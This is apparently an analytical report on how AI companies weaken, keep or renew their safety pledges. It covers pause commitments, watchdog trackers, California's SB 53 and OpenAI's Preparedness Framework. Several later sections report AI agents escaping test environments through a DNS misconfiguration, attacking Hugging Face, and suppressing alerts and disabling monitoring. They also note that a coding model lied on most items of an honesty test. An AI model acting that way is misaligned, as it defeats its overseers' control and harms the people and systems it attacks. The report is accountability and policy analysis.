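Some commitments can weaken even if nobody edits them. Several developers judge the risk from their models relative to the risk that competitors' models already pose. If one company lowers its standards, the others can accept more risk under the same wording, which in turn allows their competitors to accept more.

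Precise limits make a retreat easier to see. A company that had promised to keep the annual chance of some disaster below one in a million would have to change the number in its pledge to accept one in a thousand. Every developer in the assessment scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe", which a company can interpret more loosely without editing the document.

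An overall score can also hide a company's retreat from a pledge. If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5 percentage points. A company that fell from 50% to zero on its pause commitment would lose less than one point overall. If it also appointed a senior risk officer and rose from zero to 75% on that criterion, its total score would go up. The real weights are unequal, but any total that adds up unrelated promises has this problem.

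Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company. They also told the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

The framework assessment's practical complaint is that change logs are missing. Without a list of edits and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already agreed to explain changes in their approach, so keeping a log would mostly fulfill an existing promise.

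California law may now give companies another reason to prefer loose wording. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. Anthropic (2026) describes two separate documents on its hub: a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Splitting them presumably lets a company promise more in the voluntary document without increasing its legal exposure. It also lets the company weaken the voluntary document without changing its legal framework.

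### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model released with ASL-3 protections. The standard specifies which kinds of attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights, and the revision removed the most sophisticated insiders from its scope.

The timing looks bad. Like other pledges about dangerous models, this one required little until a model triggered it. Keeping the old wording could then have meant delaying the release until Anthropic's security was good enough. Anthropic may have concluded in good faith that the original standard was too demanding at this level, but it did so just as the standard was about to constrain it. That constraint explains the change well enough without any influence from critics, who complained afterwards.

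Whether this was a quiet withdrawal is debatable, because the policy's changelog records it. A slightly earlier edit shows that readers can miss a change even when the company discloses it. After Opus 4 came out, a critical article said that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, to define the next safety level in advance. Anthropic had dropped that promise in March. A clarification later added to the article said that Anthropic's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change, but that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from that page, did discuss it.

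A reader who compared the two texts line by line would have found the edit in March. It became a public controversy about two months later, when a new model made the missing promise relevant. Anthropic had met the minimum standard for disclosure, but people still felt misled. A sentence about the edit in the summary of changes might have prevented that.

The Anthropic hub of 28 August 2025 still linked to a copy of the Responsible Scaling Policy dated 15 October 2024, though the company had revised the policy twice since then. The older copy contained a stricter security standard. The outdated link was probably due to neglect, since it only made Anthropic look more committed than it was and easier to accuse of a breach.

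### Weaker pause commitments at four companies

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments. Some of them had made the pause depend on what competitors did.

The institute collected public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewers disagreed.

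The panel leans towards concern about catastrophic risk. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on it and that several reviewers are prominent advocates. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, has publicly criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. Other reviewers come from academic centres in Oxford and Beijing. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers modify their models and build their own safeguards.

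These leanings matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new wording of a policy. People can disagree about how serious the weakening is, and GovAI was less concerned about Anthropic's change than the reviewers were.

The institute's summary doesn't separate announced changes from unannounced ones. Anthropic was open about its withdrawal in February 2026. OpenAI published its revised framework in 2025, though critics disputed how clearly it had disclosed what was removed. The finding therefore doesn't show that all four companies went back on their word in secret.

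The reviewers don't suggest that criticism caused these changes. They point to conditions about competitors. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter item about Anthropic's 2026 decision, attributes it to growing profit incentives. These are critics' interpretations, but critics might be expected to notice if companies cited them as a reason to weaken or withdraw pledges.

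All four companies that had weakened their pause pledges still answered the survey from the institute, a persistent critic. This suggests that they were not simply hiding from scrutiny. According to Axios, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, while the other five companies did. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, sees the higher response rate as a sign that the companies care, and says the survey is influencing their internal discussions. But he has an interest in thinking so, and filling in a questionnaire is much easier than pausing.

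### How watchdogs find edits

Watchdogs detect most edits by saving copies of a page and comparing them. In *Terms of Service Tracker*, eric-mc2 describes a program that downloads each policy page, computes the differences from the previous copy and rates how significant they are. In *TOSBack*, Willison described a tracker from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that was already comparing copies of 44 website policies in 2009.

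Several such trackers now monitor AI companies, including the Midas Project's Watchtower. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has checked documents from 12 AI services twice a day since November 2025. Open Terms Archive's earlier collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, grew to cover 141 documents from 48 services between September 2023 and December 2025.

Frequent checks catch edits that a company reverses within a day or two, but the software only compares words, so a person has to decide whether an edit weakens a promise, moves it to another page or corrects a typing error. If Anthropic's hub lost the White House commitments in a careless reorganisation, a tracker would have recorded the same deletion as if the company had meant to renounce them. A tracker may also miss a new version of a policy if the company publishes it as a separate file and leaves the old one untouched.

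Some policies change without any edit to a web page. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly asks AI models about more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse to answer. They tested OpenAI and DeepSeek models and found evidence that this monitoring can reveal changes in company policy, including unannounced ones.

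The technique suits rules about what a model may say, but it would be much less useful for most of the pledges safety critics care about. A chatbot's answers can't show whether its developer still tests for bioweapon skills before a release or would stop training a dangerous model.

Companies can make the comparison easier by keeping old versions available. By July 2026, Anthropic's hub linked to archived copies for each half-year since January 2025. If a commitment disappeared again, readers could check the older copies without relying on a watchdog to have saved one.

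### Why better monitoring finds more quiet withdrawals

The number of quiet withdrawals that watchdogs find depends on how many occur and how likely watchdogs are to notice each one. Suppose companies make 20 a year. If watchdogs notice a quarter of them, the public learns of five. If better software raises that share to three-quarters, the public learns of 15, even though companies are behaving as before.

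Monitoring should also discourage some companies from withdrawing pledges quietly. In the earlier example, a pledge brought a benefit of 4 and withdrawing it openly carried a penalty of 2. Suppose a company that withdraws quietly keeps the benefit if nobody notices, but otherwise loses it and incurs a penalty of 3, slightly more than for an open withdrawal. If the chance of being noticed is s, its expected payoff is 4(1 − s) − 3s, or 4 − 7s.

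If the pledge costs 5 to keep, keeping it yields −1, so the company prefers to withdraw quietly until s reaches about 71%. If the pledge costs 8, the company's best alternative to withdrawing quietly is to withdraw openly, which yields −2, so it prefers to withdraw quietly until s reaches about 86%. Above those levels, monitoring leads the first company to keep its pledge and the second to announce its withdrawal. Both results are better for the public than a secret edit.

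The number of quiet withdrawals detected can rise even as the actual number falls. If the detection rate goes from a quarter to three-quarters and companies respond by halving their quiet withdrawals from 20 to ten, watchdogs will find an average of 7.5 instead of five. A newspaper could then report a surge in broken promises even though companies had withdrawn fewer pledges without notice.

Changes in coverage distort the numbers too. The older Open Terms Archive collection stopped in December 2025, and the newer European one follows a quarter as many services. Someone who counted edits without allowing for this might conclude that AI companies had suddenly stopped rewriting their policies. A fairer comparison would use the same documents throughout and recover earlier versions from web archives, though it could only include pages that somebody had saved.

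### Did the criticism come first?

The public usually learns about a quiet withdrawal because a critic found it, so criticism will seem to follow such withdrawals even if earlier criticism helped cause some of them. The recorded complaints about the deletion from Anthropic's hub and the change to its security standard came after the edits. Earlier complaints might have been private, or might have concerned another promise that the company dropped at the same time.

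The larger studies don't resolve this because none of them set out to compare the date of each change with the dates of earlier complaints about the same promise. Wang and colleagues measured public evidence at one date, while the framework assessment and the Future of Life Institute recorded that promises had weakened.

Their results could be used for a better test because they record specific criticisms. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that 11 companies, including Palantir, were securing their model weights. If public criticism makes companies retreat from their pledges, those 11 should since have dropped or softened that commitment more often than the five that scored better. The institute has published its index since November 2024, so researchers could also check whether companies later weakened the promises that were marked down in an earlier edition.

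The cost of keeping a promise would complicate the comparison, because a high cost may lead a company both to score badly on the promise and to drop it.

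## OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, revised it in April 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it again. Critics complained throughout. Both versions are public, so anyone can check what happened to the promises they criticized. This allows a small test, using one company, of whether criticism leads firms to withdraw pledges.

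### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of the framework a beta and "a living document". The company said it would track four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, or to do AI research on its own.

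OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once before adding safeguards and once after. It could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if every one was high or below. The ratings before safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft.

To count as critical in cybersecurity, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In persuasion, it had to be able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

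OpenAI also promised to test versions of its models that had been fine-tuned for misuse, and to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he was very happy the framework existed. But he found it vague in several places, thought its critical thresholds were too high, and warned that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. OpenAI could have answered all of these criticisms by making stronger commitments.

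### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, replaced the four levels with two, High and Critical.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
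| Condition for further development | High or below after safeguards | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Exploits unknown flaws in all software projects | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems |

Some of these changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the toughest requirements would apply sooner. It also promised to publish Safeguards Reports assessing how well its protections worked, according to The Decoder.

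Other changes gave OpenAI more room. The 2025 framework replaced a rating on a defined scale with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is harder to dispute. The promise to halt also became looser on one reading. In 2023 OpenAI had to reduce the risk before it could continue. Under the 2025 table, it must stop only until it has "specified" safeguards that would be good enough, which could mean writing the standard rather than meeting it. This is not the most natural reading, because the document elsewhere requires actual safeguards during development, but a company in a hurry could use it.

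OpenAI said it revised the framework because its models were close to being able to cause severe harm, which meant it had to plan safeguards as well as measure capabilities. It also said it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up, which it would supplement with periodic deeper checks.

The second version also introduced a competitor clause. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Anthropic had added a similar clause six months earlier. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's version as soon as it appeared. OpenAI can't use the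 clause quietly without breaking its promise to acknowledge adjustments, but outsiders would struggle to check its claim about overall risk.

### Why persuasion went

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barred the release of a model that was too persuasive, but the 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address the problem through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

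OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit the framework's new criteria. The framework now covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. Political manipulation is usually slow, and opponents can respond to it.

Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was picturing ordinary, reversible harms, and that the danger would not stay ordinary as models improved. He thought a sufficiently persuasive model might even win over other AI systems. He also quoted an assessment by o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring the category, though this is weak evidence. His better objection concerned dangers that nobody had thought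 of yet. The 2023 version treated "unknown unknowns" as something to search for continually, and he objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework only once such a danger had become known.

### Had critics caught OpenAI breaking these promises?

OpenAI dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models after Adler and the Financial Times had questioned how well the company was keeping it. The new version of the framework also made frequent releases and faster tests part of OpenAI's stated approach.

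Critics attacked OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework, but there doesn't seem to have been a prominent complaint beforehand that the company was failing to test for it. The competitor clause was a new permission, so OpenAI could not have broken it before.

The revision therefore removed one promise that critics had used against OpenAI and another, on persuasion, that they apparently had not. OpenAI's wish to concentrate on sudden, catastrophic harm explains the removal of the persuasion promise better than criticism does. The burden of repeated fine-tuning in a period of frequent releases could explain the other removal. Two cases are too few to show whether criticized promises are dropped more often, but they do show that OpenAI was willing to give up a promise that nobody had caught it breaking.

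### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a precaution the company took without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

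These measures were mostly meant to stop customers from misusing the model. The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. Five days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. The watchdog argued that the company had therefore violated California's SB 53.

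The dispute is about how to read one row of a table. One column describes the risk of models that could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The next column, which lists what the company must do, requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's defence, that the model had not shown such autonomy, works only if the autonomy condition in the first column also limits the safeguard requirement in the second.

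The plain wording supports the Midas Project's reading, because the requirement itself contains no such condition. A second table in the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, since it lists a misalignment report among the responses to long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune that the Midas Project was wrong but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

OpenAI tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report it released with the model, five days before Fortune published the allegation, so the published criticism can't have prompted the clarification. OpenAI may have noticed that its text and plans didn't match and expected objections, in which case the prospect of criticism prompted it to clarify.

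OpenAI seems not to have changed the framework's wording. Seven months later, its *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the April 2025 version. Someone who read only the framework would not have learnt how the company interpreted it. No authority appears to have taken public action over the release, so neither interpretation of the framework has been tested legally.

### How SB 53 changes the choice

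SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must not make misleading statements about their compliance.

SB 53 makes quiet withdrawal harder because secretly removing an important promise from the required framework violates the law. The Seoul signatories had already agreed to explain changes in their approach, but they faced no fine if they didn't. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken a promise if it says so and gives a reason.

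Precise promises also become riskier. In the earlier pledge example, when outsiders notice only a fifth of breaches, breaking the pledge yields 2 and replacing it with a vague one yields 1. If the law raises the loss from a detected breach from 10 to 16, breaking the pledge yields 0.8, so the company rewords it instead. The duty to justify changes discourages rewording by inviting more criticism of it. But for the company whose pledge costs 5 to keep, keeping it would be the best choice only if the loss from that criticism rose from 1 to more than 3 and outsiders noticed nearly a third of breaches.

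The law's fines are small for a company like OpenAI. An official finding that it had misled the public would probably worry it more.

OpenAI found another way to limit its exposure when it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The company identifies this document as its framework under the California act and describes it as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law.

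If OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it can now answer anyone who repeats the Midas Project's argument by saying that SB 53 obliges it to follow a different document. It can also argue that the duty to publish reasons for changes doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may still offer some protection, since a company that falsely described its handling of catastrophic risk could violate the law whichever document it used.

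The law gives every large developer a reason to separate its legal and voluntary frameworks, so OpenAI had enough reason to do so without the allegation. Anthropic had separated its own in December 2025, before the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and before the law took effect. OpenAI's separation came less than four months after the allegation, which may have made its lawyers more anxious.

The Frontier Governance Framework is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI needs under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Outsiders who compare successive summaries may not see every change to the fuller text.

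### Astra and the promise to halt

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 came close to the danger described in the disputed row of the table. By early August, OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, had done so well in tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, even if OpenAI never intends to sell the model. The table compares these requirements with what OpenAI did. The information for August comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

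| Required at Critical | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, before classifying the model |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, encrypted the model weights more strongly and added monitoring |
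| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release on 3 September |

OpenAI's pause on Astra in August was narrower than a full halt, but the text of the framework did not yet require one because OpenAI had not classified the model. OpenAI therefore acted earlier than it had to. But OpenAI decides when a model counts as Critical, and by the time it made that decision about Astra, it also considered its safeguards good enough for release. As a result, the promise to halt never visibly forced it to stop all work on the model.

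A supporter could call this good planning, since the purpose of watching a threshold is to have safeguards ready when a model reaches it. A critic could answer that a company can always avoid the halt by delaying the classification until it is ready to proceed. To judge which view is right, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI's internal tests first showed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and what standard its safeguards had to meet. The 2025 framework postponed setting the safeguard standard for the Critical level.

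OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations before offering it to ordinary subscribers, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. In November the company offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected security customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

### The pauses of August and September

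On 18 August OpenAI said it had also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on other models for two weeks. In this late stage of training, a model learns from feedback on its actions. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

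Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. This is a much larger burden on the company than restoring a paragraph to a website.

A second, more sudden stop followed on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account.

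It is hard to credit critics with either pause, because OpenAI had just learnt that its models could break out of their test environments and attack another company. It acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident had shown its safety assumptions were too weak, but insisted that the new rules were part of a wider tightening. Public anger may have made the pauses longer or the announcements more detailed, but the company had strong reasons to stop without it.

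Still, what happened in the summer of 2026 is evidence against the simple prediction that criticism makes a company promise less. OpenAI was under far more pressure than in April 2025, and it tightened its conduct. The criticism was also different. In 2025, critics had asked whether the company was running certain tests, and it could end that complaint by dropping its promise to run them. In 2026, they were worried about models attacking other companies' computers, and editing the framework would not have satisfied them.

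### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also accuses the company of misleading people by assuring them that the tests were strictly controlled, while failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on either accusation.

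The first accusation would stand even if OpenAI had never promised anything. In the earlier pledge example, penalties of this type don't discourage companies from making pledges. The second accusation does depend on what the company said. Keeping legal and voluntary frameworks separate offers limited protection against it, because a state can use general consumer law against misleading statements in a blog post. A prosecutor could therefore still pursue a company over a promise it had moved out of its SB 53 document.

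Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's statement that agents used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise. If candid reports supply evidence for lawsuits, company lawyers have a reason to make the next report less candid.

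But saying less may not be safer. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about more than 80 occasions on which, he says, it admitted losing control of agents during testing. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had been transparent, citing the technical and independent reports it had published, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found. If a court gave OpenAI credit for those reports, other companies would have a reason to publish their own.

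### New rules, but not yet a new framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. It has instead described its new rules in a series of posts, so its April 2025 promises presumably remain in force, including the competitor clause and the promise to halt at Critical.

Several of the new rules are stronger than the old ones. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The 2025 framework applied its strictest development rules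 mainly to models rated Critical, while the new rules apply more widely.

Other statements are firm in tone but commit the company to less. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expected its guidelines to change. It said it was working on a framework to codify the guidelines, and until it does, critics can't easily say what would count as a breach.

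The role of internal oversight has become less clear. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the policy and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. In the November post, the company says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be loose wording rather than a change in procedure.

It is also unclear whether the team that the 2023 version put in charge of testing still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The company has given outside evaluators access to its systems, which may eventually make such disputes easier to settle.

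For now, OpenAI's practice seems to have become stricter, while its written promises have become more scattered. Critics can hold a company to what it says in a blog post, but the post has no version number or change log, and the company can replace it with another without saying which rules have lapsed. It will be much easier to judge whether the improvements last if the rewritten framework makes them requirements.

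On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, starting with a threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. In April 2025 it had responded to the same concern by reserving the right to lower its safeguards if a rival did without them. A shared limit would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution for every company that accepted it. But OpenAI also wants the limits to change as safeguards improve, so someone would have to decide when they had improved enough.

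## Criticism followed by compliance or by new pledges

OpenAI paused training and tightened its rules in 2026 while facing its heaviest criticism yet. Other companies have also come closer to meeting their pledges, or made new ones, after being criticized. If the criticism helped cause these changes, they are evidence against the claim that criticism leads companies to withdraw pledges.

### xAI's late framework

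Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covered the sixteen original signatories and used 10 February as the deadline. Ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

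xAI was among the ten, although it had published an eight-page draft that month. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's newsletter, describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI gave itself until 10 May to finish it. It missed that date too, and the Midas Project pointed this out, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had never accepted the White House commitments, but that it had promised at Seoul to disclose what its models could do.

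The fuller framework came out in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after xAI's own. In it, xAI made an unusually precise promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it can act by itself, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within an already lenient limit.

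The result is mixed. xAI kept its promise late, then explained away the failure when a model first failed its new test. But the Midas Project could catch the problem with Grok Code Fast 1 only because xAI had voluntarily included a number in its framework.

It is unclear whether criticism produced the framework. Persistent criticism preceded it, but August 2025 was also when the European Union's AI Act began to require frontier developers to have such a policy. The next version was tied even more closely to a law. xAI (2025) last updated the framework on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and states in it that the framework complies with that act.

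The other signatories provide a rough comparison. An early version of METR's list had eleven companies with published policies, and the later assessment of safety frameworks counted twelve. Most of the signatories without a published policy therefore seem not to have published one, despite bad grades from the tracker. xAI differed because it had a draft and a deadline it had set itself, so a reporter could write a story on the day the deadline passed.

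### Google's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the developer's report on a model's tests and limits. The company had promised the White House a report on each significant new model. When journalists asked, Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

Google published a short model card on 16 April, about two months before general availability. Critics called it meagre, and Google published a fuller version at the end of the month. Google had acted sooner than it had said it needed to, which is modest evidence that the complaints hurried it. But the model had also moved from "experimental" to "preview" in the meantime, which could also explain the timing.

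At the end of August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by outsiders. Google had published the model card four months earlier, so the letter could at most influence later releases.

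Google's record on model cards is better, but not perfect. It published them at launch for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. But a week before the second launch, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

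A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. Gallagher infers from the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people used an undocumented model for seven days, compared with 22 days in 2025. In both disputes Google accepted its duty to report but argued about what counted as a new release. Criticism seems to have shortened the delays without settling that question.

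### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI used to press departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Vox exposed this in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, had expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

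The evidence that criticism caused the change is far stronger here than for xAI or Google. The terms had been in place for years, OpenAI dropped them within days of the article, and Altman publicly apologised for them. No new law or rival's decision explains the timing.

The critics of OpenAI's exit terms objected to a practice rather than a pledge, so dropping the terms fully fixed the problem. If a company drops a safety pledge it has been breaking, it is no longer in breach, but nobody is any safer. A researcher who only counted policies dropped after criticism would group the exit terms with OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models, even though critics wanted the company to drop the terms and keep the tests.

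The change probably also made later criticism easier. Former employees often know which promises a company is neglecting, and those who left OpenAI can now say so without risking their equity.

### A promise to let evaluators in

By September 2026, critics had been complaining about Anthropic's weakened pledges for more than a year. In May 2025, Obsolete asked in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to reverse its retreat from the pause commitment and to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

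On 12 September, Anthropic made a new pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers slow down, and it set out three steps. Two of them depend on other companies and governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the remaining one, which was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

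The pledge was fairly specific about access. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to staff directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that Anthropic acknowledged standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

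Altman responded the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and said, "we will do the same", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that criticism teaches companies to promise less. Anthropic had good reason to know how people react to a broken promise, yet it made a new promise. It also made its other promises easier to check by inviting in people whose job would be to find breaches.

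A less flattering reading is that Anthropic had less to fear from inspectors than it would have had a year earlier, because it had dropped its most burdensome pledge in February and much of what remained was already in place. In the earlier pledge example, a better chance of being caught matters only to a company that might break its word. Infobae makes the related point that evaluators let other people see what Anthropic is doing but don't slow it down, and that the steps that would slow it down all depend on somebody else.

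### Why Anthropic and OpenAI made it

Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He also acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic, but did not give criticism of the company as a reason for slowing down.

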